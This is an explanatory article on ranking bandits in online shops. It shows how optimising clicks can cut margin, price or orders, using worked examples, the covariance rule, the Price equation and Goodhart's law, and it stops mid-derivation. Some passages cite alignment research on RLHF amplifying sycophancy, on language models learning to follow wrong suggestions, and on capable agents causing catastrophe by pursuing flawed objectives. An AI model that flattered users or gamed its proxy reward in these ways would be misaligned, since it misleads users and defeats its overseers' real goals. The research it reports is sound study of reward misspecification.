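# When a ranking bandit raises its relevance score while price, margin and other unmeasured objectives fall

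## What a ranking bandit is and how it learns from one reward

A ranking bandit is a system that repeatedly chooses which items to show a user and in which order, records how the user responds to those items, and adjusts its later choices to collect more reward. Online shops use ranking bandits to order search results and recommendations, and news sites use them to pick headlines. The reward is a single number, very often a count of clicks.

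The name comes from the slot machine, once known as a "one-armed bandit". *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a gambler facing a machine with several levers, or arms, each of which pays out at an unknown rate. She can learn the rates only by pulling the arms, and whenever she tries an uncertain arm, she gives up a pull of the best arm so far. In a shop, the arms are things to display, and the system knows something about the user and the items before it chooses. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) calls this the contextual bandit problem. In that paper, which recommends articles on Yahoo's front page, the reward is 1 if the reader clicks and 0 if not.

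The rule that gives the probability of each choice in each context is a policy, written $\pi$. Saito, Aihara and colleagues (2020), in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, define the value of a policy as its average reward:

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x),\;a\sim\pi(a\mid x),\;r\sim p(r\mid x,a)}[\,r\,]$$

Here $x$ is the context, $a$ the choice and $r$ the reward. One policy is better than another exactly when its $V$ is higher. Price, profit and anything else the shop's managers want count toward $V$ only if someone has included them in $r$. An omitted objective is an outcome that matters to the business but is not included in $r$.

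### One query through the cycle

Suppose a shopper types "ring" into the search box at Etsy, a marketplace for handmade and vintage goods. The catalogue is too large to score every item carefully, so a first stage, retrieval, cuts it to a few hundred candidates that match the query. A second stage sorts those by the predicted chance of some action, such as a click or a purchase. In *Interpretable Attribute-based Action-aware Bandits for Within-Session Personalization in E-commerce*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2021) designed a bandit that reorders the results of these two stages. Its arms are attributes such as colour and material, and for each attribute it keeps a probability distribution over how likely this shopper is to like it. To order a page, the bandit draws one value at random from each distribution, scores each ring by adding up the contributions of its attributes, and sorts the rings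 by score.

The bandit then learns from what the shopper does. In one example, one shopper clicks on a pair of gemstone rings and another adds a diamond ring to the basket. The update raises "gemstone" and "rose gold", among others, for the first shopper, and "diamond" and "oval cut" for the second. It also lowers attributes that appeared only on items the shopper ignored. On the next page, the first shopper sees gemstone rings at the top and the second sees diamonds. The update gives a basket addition more weight than a click, but does not use the ring's price or what Etsy earned on it.

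Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, defined the arms differently. *Using Contextual Bandit models in large action spaces at Instacart*, by Vengerov, Gudla and colleagues, explains that treating each ordered list as an arm is impractical, because a few hundred candidates allow far too many orderings. Treating each item as an arm is also awkward, because a shopper's response to an item depends on what is shown beside it. Their first bandit instead chose between existing rankers: a simple linear model that did well on plain queries such as "milk", and a nonlinear, personalised one that suited vague queries such as "healthy snack". The reward was the number of items a shopper added to the basket per search. In an A/B test, which assigns users at random to the old system or the new one, the bandit raised that number by 0.66% over the neural-network ranker.

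### Only the items on show produce data

Li and colleagues stress that a bandit gets no feedback on the arms it did not choose. In ranking, this means that most candidates get no feedback. *Problem Formulation over Feature Engineering* (Watanabe, Shido and colleagues, 2026) describes the home feed at Mercari, a Japanese marketplace where individuals sell to one another. The feed retrieves 500 candidates per user and displays at most 50, so at least 450 get no response in that session, and the log doesn't show what the response would have been. Mercari's reranker is not a bandit, but a bandit ranking the same feed would also get no feedback on those candidates.

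A ranker trained once on fixed labels does not have this problem. *Optimizing Ranking Systems Online as Bandits* (Chang Li, 2021) describes this older practice, in which human workers judge how well each document fits each query and engineers fit a ranker to those judgements. The judgements stay the same whatever the ranker then does. *Learning from User Interactions with Rankings* (Oosterhuis, 2020) lists other problems with fixed labels: they are expensive, no expert can judge a personal recommendation, and expert judgements often differ from what users prefer. Labels also become outdated, as in Chang Li's example of the query "corona", which mostly meant a beer until early 2020.

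Clicks are plentiful and reflect such changes as they happen. But the bandit can collect clicks only on the items it shows, and as Saito and colleagues note, the log overrepresents whatever the system already favours. An item that the policy stops showing keeps its last estimate, even if that estimate is wrong.

### How a bandit explores

A greedy system, which always takes the arm with the highest estimate, can therefore keep choosing a worse arm indefinitely. Russo and colleagues give an example in which arms 1 and 2 have had a thousand trials each, with 600 and 400 successes, while arm 3 has had five trials and two successes. The greedy system will very probably keep choosing arm 1 forever, even though five trials are weak evidence that arm 3 is worse.

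Epsilon-greedy is the crudest remedy. It takes the greedy arm with probability $1-\epsilon$ and otherwise picks an arm at random. It will eventually try arm 3 enough times to judge it fairly, but it will explore just as often with arm 2, which is almost certainly not the best.

LinUCB, the algorithm of Li and colleagues, adds a bonus for uncertainty. It assumes that the expected reward of arm $a$ is a linear function of a feature vector $\mathbf{x}_{t,a}$ describing the user and the item at trial $t$, and it chooses

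$$a_t=\arg\max_{a}\,\bigl[\,\hat r_{t,a}+\alpha\,s_{t,a}\,\bigr],\qquad \hat r_{t,a}=\hat{\boldsymbol\theta}_a\cdot\mathbf{x}_{t,a},\qquad s_{t,a}=\sqrt{\mathbf{x}_{t,a}\cdot(\mathbf{A}_a^{-1}\,\mathbf{x}_{t,a})}$$

Here $\hat r_{t,a}$ is the predicted reward, and $\hat{\boldsymbol\theta}_a$ contains the weights fitted so far. The uncertainty $s_{t,a}$ is large when the system has seen few similar cases for that arm, because the matrix $\mathbf{A}_a$ accumulates the feature vectors of past trials. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much weight that uncertainty gets. On a Yahoo log of over 33 million events, LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored context.

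Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, keeps a distribution of plausible success rates for each arm, draws one value from each, and takes the arm with the highest draw. For rewards of 0 or 1 the distribution is a beta distribution with two counters, and the whole of the learning is

$$(\alpha_k,\beta_k)\leftarrow(\alpha_k+r,\;\beta_k+1-r)$$

for the arm $k$ that the system just showed. (This $\alpha_k$ is a counter, unrelated to LinUCB's constant.) In the three-arm case Thompson sampling picks the arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, which are also the probabilities that each is the best arm on the evidence so far. So it tests arm 3 fairly often and leaves arm 2 alone.

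The basic version assumes that success rates stay constant, but real ones may change. *Odds-Ratio Thompson Sampling* (2026) reanalyses a week in which the Japanese fashion shop ZOZOTOWN showed 80 items uniformly at random, and finds that the items' click rates shifted relative to one another during that week. A live system therefore has reason to keep exploring. Whichever rule it follows, its estimates use only $r$, so two jackets with the same record of clicks have the same counters, even if one sells at ten times the price of the other.

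### Position bias

A click also depends on where the item stood, because users look at the top of a page more than the bottom. *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank in eCommerce Search* (2018), a study of eBay's search, finds that rankers trained with a correction for this do better on offline measures than one trained without. A common correction rests on the position-based click model. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) uses it in a form where the chance that a user examines a result depends on its rank alone. Beyza, Ernst and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Rank in the Position Based Model with Bandit Feedback*, write it as

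$$P(\text{click}\mid x,a,\ell)=q_\ell\cdot\gamma_{x,a}$$

where $q_\ell$ is the probability that the user examines position $\ell$ and $\gamma_{x,a}$ is the relevance of item $a$ in context $x$. The model treats the two as independent.

Suppose every shopper looks at first place and 40% look at third. A kettle with relevance 0.10 in third place gets clicks from 4% of shoppers, and a kettle with relevance 0.06 in first place gets clicks from 6%. Raw click rates therefore rank the less relevant kettle higher, and dividing each rate by its $q_\ell$ corrects the order. Beyza and colleagues build the same correction into versions of LinUCB and Thompson sampling that observe whether each position was clicked and use the total number of clicks on the list as the reward.

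The correction depends on accurate estimates of $q_\ell$. One method Beyza and colleagues try assumes that every user examines the first position, which fails if another system moves the whole block further down the page. Even a perfect correction only makes the click a better measure of relevance.

### DCG and NDCG

Before a ranker goes live, a team usually scores it on stored data. A common score is discounted cumulative gain, or DCG. Each item carries a relevance label, say 0, 1 or 2, and for the top $k$ places

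$$\mathrm{DCG@}k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{2^{\,rel_i}-1}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad \mathrm{NDCG@}k=\frac{\mathrm{DCG@}k}{\mathrm{IDCG@}k}$$

where $rel_i$ is the label of the item in place $i$ and IDCG is the DCG of the best possible order. NDCG, the normalised form, therefore runs from 0 to 1. (Some teams put $rel_i$ itself in the numerator.)

NDCG depends only on the items' labels and their places in the ranking. For example, three items with labels 2, 1 and 0 have gains of 3, 1 and 0, and the divisors for the three places are 1, 1.585 and 2. The best order gives $3+1/1.585=3.631$. Swapping the first two items gives $1+3/1.585=2.893$, so NDCG is $2.893/3.631$, or about 0.80.

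The relevance score then depends heavily on where the labels come from. *Unified Ranking Across Retrieval Channels* (2026), on e-commerce search, takes them from shoppers' past behaviour and computes NDCG over the first eight places, where most of the engagement happens. Human judges can produce different labels. *Que2Engage* (2023), on search at Facebook Marketplace, describes raters who follow a guideline about text and images and don't consider whether the product's price or condition is appealing, although both strongly affect what users engage with.

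### What a shop wants and what its log holds

Clicks are rarely what a shop is after for their own sake. Its managers may want orders, a certain level of prices, and a high gross merchandise value (GMV), the total price of the goods sold through the platform. They may want margin, which is what the seller or platform keeps from a sale after the cost of the item, and also few returns and customers who come back. These outcomes become known at very different times, and the typical position is roughly this:

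| Outcome | When the shop knows it | In the ranking log? |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Within seconds | Yes |
| Price of items shown | Before display | Often, as an item feature |
| Orders | Minutes to days later | After matching with order records |
| GMV | With the order | After matching with order records |
| Margin | Once costs and discounts are in | Seldom |
| Returns | Days or weeks after delivery | Seldom |
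| Repeat custom | Weeks or months later | Seldom; needs customer histories |

The public log from ZOZOTOWN is a fair example. Saito and colleagues list features of the user and the item, the item's position, the probability that the policy displayed it there, and whether the user clicked. The item features include price, but the policies are compared by click rate, which was 0.50% of impressions for Thompson sampling and 0.35% for random display. Those figures don't measure whether shoppers bought more or spent more.

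Platforms often measure more than clicks in an A/B test. *UGR* (2026) reports a test on the Chinese shopping platform Taobao that measured engagement, transactions (up 3.29%) and GMV (up 2.10%). It also used advertising measures as guardrails, which are outcomes the team checks for harm before keeping a change. *Balancing Trial and Reorder* (2026) reports a test on a delivery service that tracked conversion and the rate at which customers order from a store for the first time. Neither test has margin or returns among its main metrics.

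### Why teams reward clicks anyway

A proxy is a measured quantity that serves as the reward in place of the outcome the business wants. Teams have good practical reasons for using one, and the first is that the proxy often occurs more frequently than the outcome. In a sample of Mercari's data that Watanabe and colleagues describe, 30.8% of rows had a tap and 1.28% a purchase within seven days, so purchases were about 24 times rarer than taps. By a rough calculation, a system needs about 100 events to estimate a rate to within about 10% (one standard error). At ZOZOTOWN's click rate, that takes 20,000 impressions of an item. For an event 24 times rarer, it takes 480,000.

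Purchase labels also take time to arrive. Mercari's later training pipeline waited seven days for them to mature, whereas Etsy's bandit has to react before the shopper leaves. Purchases are harder than clicks to credit to a single item, because several items and parts of the page may have contributed to them. *Click A, Buy B* (Zeng, Jaspal and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a significant number of sessions that end in a purchase, the user clicks on one product and buys another.

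The choice assumes that more clicks will also improve the other objectives, and sometimes they do. *Equip Pre-ranking with Target Attention by Residual Quantization* (2025) describes a Taobao model, not a bandit, that was trained on clicks alone and raised clicks by 0.57%, conversion by 4.59% and GMV by 7.57%. The paper attributes these gains to Taobao's wider system, which already favoured items of high transaction value, so a model learning which items had reached shoppers also learned to favour that value. This is plausible, but the main evidence offered for it is the gains themselves. If it is right, the click objective did well because another part of the system already favoured sales. At Mercari, by contrast, Watanabe and colleagues found that rerankers trained on taps raised taps but lowered purchases.

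A ranking bandit can therefore work as designed and raise clicks or judged relevance while average price, margin, orders or revenue fall, because its learning rule does not include them.

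## How raising one score moves the objectives left out of it

A click bandit changes only how often each item appears. If the items that gain exposure earn less per appearance than the items that lose it, margin falls, even though the system isn't designed to lower it.

### One slot and four items

A shop has a single slot and four items that could fill it.

| Item | Click rate | Orders per click | Price | Margin per order | Margin per impression |
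|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 60 | 15 | 0.150 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.10 | 50 | 10 | 0.120 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.08 | 30 | 5 | 0.060 |
| D | 0.18 | 0.05 | 20 | 2 | 0.018 |

The last column is the product of click rate, orders per click and margin per order. These numbers are deliberately extreme, because ranking the items by clicks gives the exact reverse of ranking them by margin.

If each item gets a quarter of 10,000 impressions, the shop collects 1,375 clicks, 107.5 orders and 870 of margin. A click bandit settles on D, which brings 1,800 clicks, 90 orders and 180 of margin. Clicks rise by 31%, but margin falls by 79%. Orders fall by only 16%, so most of the lost margin comes from a change in what people buy. Margin per order drops from about 8.1 to 2, and the average price of an order halves from about 40 to 20.

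### The covariance rule

A live bandit shifts exposure gradually, and a simple model of the shift gives a general rule. Let $r(a)$ be the expected reward of item $a$ per impression, here its click rate, and let $m(a)$ be its expected margin per impression. Start from a policy $\pi_0$ and tilt it towards reward:

$$\pi_\lambda(a)=\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{\lambda r(a)}}{Z(\lambda)},\qquad Z(\lambda)=\sum_b \pi_0(b)\,e^{\lambda r(b)}$$

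At $\lambda=0$ nothing has changed, and as $\lambda$ grows the item with the highest reward takes over. Differentiating shows how fast each item's exposure moves:

$$\frac{d\pi_\lambda(a)}{d\lambda}=\pi_\lambda(a)\,\bigl(r(a)-\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r]\bigr)$$

An item gains exposure when its reward is above the current average and loses it when its reward is below. Multiplying by $m(a)$ and summing over the items gives the rate at which expected margin changes:

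$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\mathbb{E}_\lambda[m]=\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r\,m]-\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r]\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[m]=\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(r,m)$$

So margin rises or falls according to its covariance with reward under the current policy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves this identity for language models trained on human preferences, where the quantity outside the reward is agreement with a user's false belief. The algebra is the same for any other quantity, including margin.

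Replacing $m$ with $r$ turns the covariance into the variance of the reward, which is never negative. The reward therefore rises as long as the items shown differ in reward. *A convexity property of expectations under exponential weights* (Balázs and Seppäläinen, 2007) also divides the covariance by the variance to get the change in the other quantity per unit of reward gained.

In the example, under equal exposure, the covariance is about −0.0016 and the variance about 0.0009. Each extra click therefore costs about 1.7 of margin at the start. Click rates are small numbers, so $\lambda$ has to reach the tens before much happens:

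| λ | D's share of exposure | Clicks per 10,000 | Orders | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 1,375 | 107.5 | 870 |
| 10 | 37% | 1,467 | 105.8 | 715 |
| 20 | 49% | 1,553 | 103.4 | 572 |
| 50 | 77% | 1,714 | 96.5 | 311 |
| 100 | 95% | 1,784 | 91.5 | 203 |
| No limit | 100% | 1,800 | 90 | 180 |

A team may report a score that is not the bandit's own reward, for instance by training the bandit on clicks and reporting judged relevance. In that case, according to *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025), the reported score rises if it covaries positively with whatever drives the tilt, and the true value stalls or falls if its covariance with the same quantity is zero or negative.

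### Bandits that do not follow the exponential path

The exponential form is exact for a system that maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from its starting policy. LinUCB and Thompson sampling shift exposure by other rules. A more general identity covers them too, and it comes from evolutionary biology, where it is called the Price equation. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it for a model in training. In ranking terms, let $\omega(a)$ be an item's new exposure divided by its old exposure. Then, for a step of any size,

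$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[m]=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,m)+\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta m]$$

with both terms averaged over the old policy. The jump from equal exposure to D alone has $\omega$ equal to 0, 0, 0 and 4. The first term is then −0.069 per impression, which is the loss of 690 found above. The second term covers changes in the items themselves. It would be negative if, for example, sellers noticed that cheap items were rising and cut their prices to keep up.

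Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, stresses that the equation is only a way to describe change and assumes nothing about its causes. It therefore always holds, but it cannot predict whether a given shop's margin will fall. That depends on the sign of the covariance, which has to be measured.

Soubki and colleagues checked the identity in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions per prompt. They gave some actions a trait that was not part of the reward, and varied only how common the trait was and how strongly it correlated with rewarded quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive, declined when it was negative, and could not change when no action had it. The set-up is close to a contextual bandit, since each prompt gets one action and one reward.

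They then trained a small language model on arithmetic questions, rewarding only correct answers, and put a suggested answer in each prompt. When at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. Training strengthened the tendency to follow suggestions only because following them had correlated with being correct.

### The covariance within each query

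A ranking bandit can move exposure only among the candidates for the same query. Shapira and colleagues compute the covariance for each prompt, average it over prompts, and show that for weak tilts the sign of this average determines whether the omitted objective rises or falls. A shop would average over queries, weighting each by its traffic.

The covariance of clicks and margin can be positive across a whole catalogue even when it is negative within every query. Suppose a shop gets equal traffic for "socks" and "coats" and stocks two items of each. The socks have click rates of 0.04 and 0.06 and margins per impression of 0.02 and 0.01, while the coats have click rates of 0.14 and 0.16 and margins of 0.30 and 0.20. Across all four items the covariance is about 0.006, because coats do better than socks on both measures. Within each query it is negative. A click bandit can't show a coat to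 someone who wants socks, so it lowers margin on both queries, though an analyst using the data for the whole catalogue would have forecast a rise.

### How the sign can change

The covariance depends on the current policy, so an early measurement may not hold later. If the bandit ranks items B and D from the example and a new item E, which has a click rate of 0.05 and no margin, then equal exposure gives an average click rate of 0.117 and a margin per impression of 0.046. The covariance is positive, about 0.0005, because E has both a low click rate and no margin. The bandit therefore raises both averages at first, by taking exposure away from E.

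B also gains a little from this, since its click rate of 0.12 is just above the average. But as D's share grows, the average passes 0.12 and B starts to lose exposure too. Margin peaks at about 0.047 when the average click rate reaches 0.130, returns to its starting level at a click rate of about 0.142, and ends at 0.018, with D alone in the slot. A team that checked at the peak would have found both clicks and margin up, and might reasonably have let the system keep running.

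Rare items with a very high reward can also reverse the direction of the change. In an example by Shapira and colleagues, every response in one group has a reward of 1, while responses in the other group mostly have a reward of 0 and occasionally a large reward $R$. If the large reward is rare enough, the steady group has the higher average and gains share under a weak tilt. Under a strong tilt, the rare high-reward responses gain so much that the steady group falls below its original share. With $R=3$ for one response in ten, this happens once the tilt passes about 0.93. Similarly, if a shop's expensive items all drew moderate interest and its cheap ones were mostly ignored apart from a few hits, a weak tilt would raise the share of expensive items and a strong tilt would lower it.

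Such reversals also occur in more complex settings. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained simulated agents on imperfect versions of a true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell. That share depends on how they generated the rewards, so it cannot be used to estimate how often reversals happen in shops, but it shows that reversals can occur without a specially constructed example.

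### Where a negative covariance comes from

**Price affects clicks.** Shoppers see the price before they click, and many prefer the cheaper of two similar items. If margin is roughly a fixed share of price, clicks go up as margin per order goes down. Greminger (2021), in *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, studied this with data from the travel site Expedia, which had shown some users hotels in random order. With other attributes held equal, cheaper hotels gained more clicks and bookings from each place they moved up. The gain in clicks was over 60% smaller for a hotel at the 90th percentile of price than for one at the 10th.

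Greminger separates two effects of ranking expensive items higher. The number of sales falls (the demand effect), but each sale brings in more (the price effect). Total revenue can therefore rise or fall, as it can when a monopolist raises a price. Clicks can also favour more expensive items, as in Mercari's feed, which shifted towards them.

**Attractive items may convert badly.** In the example, D has the highest click rate and the lowest rate of orders per click. A striking photograph could cause this, as could a low price that turns out to exclude delivery. Greminger's search model allows for such items by splitting a hotel's appeal into what the list shows and what only the hotel's own page shows. Clicks depend on the list and on what the user expects to find on the page, while bookings also depend on what the page actually shows. Greminger also cites earlier work on the Expedia data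 which found that the chance of booking after a click was the same at every position. This supports treating orders per click as a property of the item, as the example does, and implies that moving an item up the list does not improve its conversion.

When two items have nearly equal click rates, a click bandit chooses between them on a small difference in clicks. Suppose two jackets have click rates of 0.100 and 0.101 and earn margins of 0.15 and 0.05 per impression. Over 10,000 impressions, a bandit that settles on the second jacket gets 10 more clicks than it would with the first but earns 1,000 less in margin, or 100 less for each extra click.

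Each jacket would need about 180,000 impressions before the gap in click rates was as large as one standard error. Until then, the choice between them depends largely on noise. Noise alone doesn't lower margin on average across many such pairs, because it favours the more expensive jacket as often as the cheaper one. Margin falls steadily only if the lower-margin jacket usually has the small advantage in clicks, as it would if shoppers slightly preferred lower prices.

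When one item moves up the page, another moves down, and the shop loses the extra amount the demoted item would have earned in the higher place. The loss depends on how unequal the places are. Suppose all four items from the first example appear on one page and shoppers examine the four places with probabilities 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. Over 10,000 page views, a random order brings about 3,160 clicks and 2,000 of margin on average, while sorting by click rate brings 3,480 clicks and 1,470 of margin. Margin falls by 27%, compared with 79% when only one item could appear. If shoppers examined every place equally, the order would make no difference under this model.

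### What a bandit adds

Any ranker trained on clicks can lower margin in these ways, even one trained only once on old data. A bandit differs in three respects.

The bandit concentrates exposure as its evidence grows. If C and D have each had 1,000 impressions, with clicks at exactly their true rates, Thompson sampling already prefers D to C in about 96% of its draws. A larger pool of candidates has much the same effect as a stronger tilt. Shapira and colleagues find that when a system draws $N$ candidates and keeps the one with the highest reward, a larger $N$ favours whatever is over-represented among the very highest scorers. Once exposure has settled on a single item, the covariance is zero because the item shown no longer varies. Recent data that show no relation between clicks and margin may therefore come from a system that has already finished lowering margin.

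A bandit also adapts to context, which can hurt or help the objectives left out of its score. Suppose half of the shop's visitors are browsers, who click on A at a rate of 0.08 and on D at 0.28. The other half are buying gifts and click on A at 0.12 and on D at 0.08. Orders per click and margins are as before. D has the higher click rate overall, so a ranker that ignores context shows D to everyone. Per 10,000 impressions, it gets 1,800 clicks and earns 180. A contextual bandit shows D to the browsers and A to the gift buyers, so it gets 2,000 clicks and earns 1,040. If both groups had preferred D, the contextual bandit would also have shown D to everyone and earned no more than the other ranker.

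Finally, a bandit collects very little data on the items it demotes. At $\lambda=100$ in the four-item example, A gets about 3 of every 10,000 impressions. One in a hundred impressions of A ends in an order, so the shop would see about one order for A per 310,000 impressions of the slot. If A's conversion doubled after the seller improved its page, the shop would have almost no data showing the change.

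### When the omitted objective rises or stays level

Margin rises with clicks as long as the two are positively correlated within queries. This is likely when the old ranking gave much of its exposure to items nobody wanted, such as item E, because replacing them improves almost every outcome. An item's appeal can also outweigh its price. In Greminger's data, hotels that drew more clicks and bookings overall also tended to gain more from a higher position, and in simulations the rankings designed for sales, revenue or consumer welfare each improved all three. However, those rankings used an estimated model of demand, not just clicks.

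Margin stays level if the candidates for a query all earn about the same per impression, or if differences in earnings are unrelated to clicks. Shapira and colleagues show that for an attribute an item either has or lacks, such as being the shop's own brand, the shift is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the initial share of exposure going to items with the attribute. This product is 0.25 when half of the exposure goes to own-brand items and about 0.01 when 99% does, so only a small shift is possible in the second case.

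The same move can also affect omitted objectives in different ways. Shifting all exposure from B to C raises clicks from 1,200 to 1,500 per 10,000 impressions and leaves orders at 120, but cuts margin from 1,200 to 600. Shifting all exposure from A to B raises orders from 100 to 120 and leaves revenue at 6,000. The average price of an order falls from 60 to 50, which would not by itself hurt the shop, but margin also falls, from 1,500 to 1,200.

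## What theory says about optimising an incomplete objective

In economics, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when an employer pays by results but can measure only some of them. Factory workers paid by the piece may make more pieces but let quality fall or neglect the machines. Teachers who earn more when test scores rise may drill pupils for the test and spend less time on creative thinking and writing.

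In their model, a worker chooses a list of efforts $t$, one for each task. The efforts bring the employer a benefit $B(t)$, cost the worker $C(t)$, and produce measured results that average $\mu(t)$. If the wage pays a rate $\alpha_i$ for each unit of result $i$, the worker picks the efforts that maximise

$$\alpha^{\top}\mu(t)-C(t)$$

The benefit $B$ does not appear here, so it affects the worker's choice only through the pay rates. Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly study the case where $C$ depends only on total effort. In that case, if the factory pays for output but not for machine care, moving an hour from care to output raises the wage and leaves $C$ unchanged, so the worker spends no time on care.

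They conclude that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the incentive pay should be for other tasks that compete with it for the worker's attention. A fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer has good measures of some tasks. The employer can also restrict what the worker does, or give the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply this to artificial agents. They argue that a designer should sometimes leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward, if including it would draw the system away from outcomes that no reward can capture. They also regard incomplete rewards as routine, because designers cannot think of every outcome and some outcomes are too costly or difficult to code.

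A ranking bandit resembles this worker in that exposure is limited, so one item gains it only when another loses it. But a bandit has no cost of effort, so halving every reward doesn't change which item a reward-maximising bandit settles on. The closest equivalent of weaker pay is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which keeps the tilt $\lambda$ small. A fixed wage has no useful equivalent, because teachers on a fixed wage still teach, whereas a bandit with a constant reward has no basis for choosing between items.

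### When a reward covers only some attributes

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask how bad the result of optimising an incomplete objective can get. They describe the world by $L$ attributes. A person's utility $U$ rises with each attribute, and each attribute $i$ has a lowest possible value $b_i$. A resource constraint $C(s)\le 0$ limits which states $s$ are possible. $C$ also rises with each attribute, so increasing one eventually requires reducing another. A machine maximises a proxy that depends on only $J<L$ of the attributes.

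Their first theorem shows that if the machine settles in a state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise the machine could lower a missing attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise one in the proxy, and score higher.

Their second theorem gives the conditions under which utility falls below any level $u$ one cares to name:

- For every $u$, the possible states with utility of at least $u$ form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
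- At least one missing attribute has a low enough minimum.

Compactness ensures that, among all possible states with utility of at least $u$, one has the highest proxy score. If the minimum for a missing attribute is low enough, a machine in that state can reduce the attribute and spend the freed resource on one in the proxy. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state with utility of at least $u$, so a machine that pushes the proxy towards its limit must end up below $u$. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without compactness some proxy can rise as far as possible while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

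Their example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. No attribute can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the feed starts at 2, 2, 6.8 and 6.8, for a utility of about 17.6. A machine that maximises a proxy, the sum of the first two attributes, at first raises utility, which reaches 20 when all four attributes are at 5. Utility then falls to 14.1 as the first two attributes rise to 7.1 and the others drop to zero. The proxy rises throughout, from 4 to 14.1.

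### How far the theorem applies to a catalogue

A shop's catalogue and slots are finite, so its loss has a limit. In the four-item example from the previous section, margin per impression cannot fall below 0.018, the margin item D earns.

The first theorem also fails for a catalogue, because each item comes with a fixed combination of clicks and margin. Suppose the shop stocks A, B and C from that example, plus an item E with a click rate of 0.05 and no margin. A click bandit settles on C, which earns 0.060 per impression, although the lowest possible value is zero. The bandit can't trade C's remaining margin for more clicks, because no item has a higher click rate and a lower margin.

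The trade-off between attributes does carry over to a shop's rankings. Once the shop has dropped the items that do badly on everything, it reaches a point where any ranking that gets more clicks gives less margin.

Losses can be catastrophic even when they are bounded. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) derives this result for a highly capable agent with a fixed, imperfect objective, keeping the true reward between −1 and 1. The argument depends on a large gap between the little harm done by an agent that acts without any information and the great harm done by one that skilfully pursues an objective unrelated to what people want.

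That gap disappears in a one-slot shop. A bandit that maximised a score unrelated to margin would on average pick an item of average margin, and so earn the same as showing items at random. A click bandit does worse than random only when the item with the highest click rate earns less than the average item. Marklund and colleagues also show that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. A bandit is limited in a comparable way, because it can only reorder items that others have listed and priced.

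### Two remedies and their conditions

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a remedy that holds every attribute missing from the proxy at its starting value. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then an equal gain in utility. In a shop, this would mean raising clicks only through rankings that leave average margin unchanged, which is close to the constrained designs discussed later. The team must first know about the attribute and measure it, which it can do for margin but hardly for an outcome that nobody has thought of.

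The other remedy is to change the proxy at regular intervals. At each step, the person rewards the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resource used. This guarantees improvement if the system doesn't move far between updates and doesn't waste resources. If it could waste resources, it could destroy much of a missing attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. When the two remedies are combined, so that each round rewards only the most and least sensitive attributes and holds the others fixed, the process converges on the best possible state.

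Ranking bandits often violate both conditions. They update within minutes or hours, while figures for margin and returns may arrive days or weeks later. And when two items have the same click rate, a bandit that optimises clicks may pick the one with the lower margin, which is waste in the model's sense.

### Goodhart's law and heavy tails

Goodhart's law is the general name for this kind of failure. The economist Charles Goodhart stated it in 1975, and the best-known wording is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study when it holds. They write the measure $M$ as the true goal $G$ plus a discrepancy $\xi$:

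$$M=G+\xi$$

In most of their results $\xi$ is independent of $G$, so $M$ and $G$ are positively correlated overall. They then examine the correlation among only the options with the highest $M$. If it falls to zero, further selection is useless, which they call the weak form of Goodhart's law. If it turns negative, further selection does harm, which is the strong form.

The outcome depends on the tail of $\xi$, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. For example, a shop might have items of which half have a true value of 1 and half 0, and keep only those whose score reaches a threshold. The table gives the share of kept items with a true value of 1 under three distributions of $\xi$.

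| Threshold | Normal (mean 0, s.d. 1) | Exponential (mean 1) | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 77% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |

In the power-law column, the chance that the discrepancy exceeds $x$ is $1/x^3$ for $x\ge 1$. To reach a score of 10, a valuable item needs a discrepancy of 9 and a worthless one needs 10. The chances are 1/729 and 1/1,000, which are close enough that a high threshold does little to separate the two groups. Under the normal distribution, a discrepancy of 10 is thousands of times rarer than one of 9, so nearly all the kept items are valuable.

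The reversal of the correlation comes from a property of power laws: the larger a discrepancy already is, the further it is likely to exceed that size. If its density falls as $x^{-\beta}$, then for high thresholds $m$

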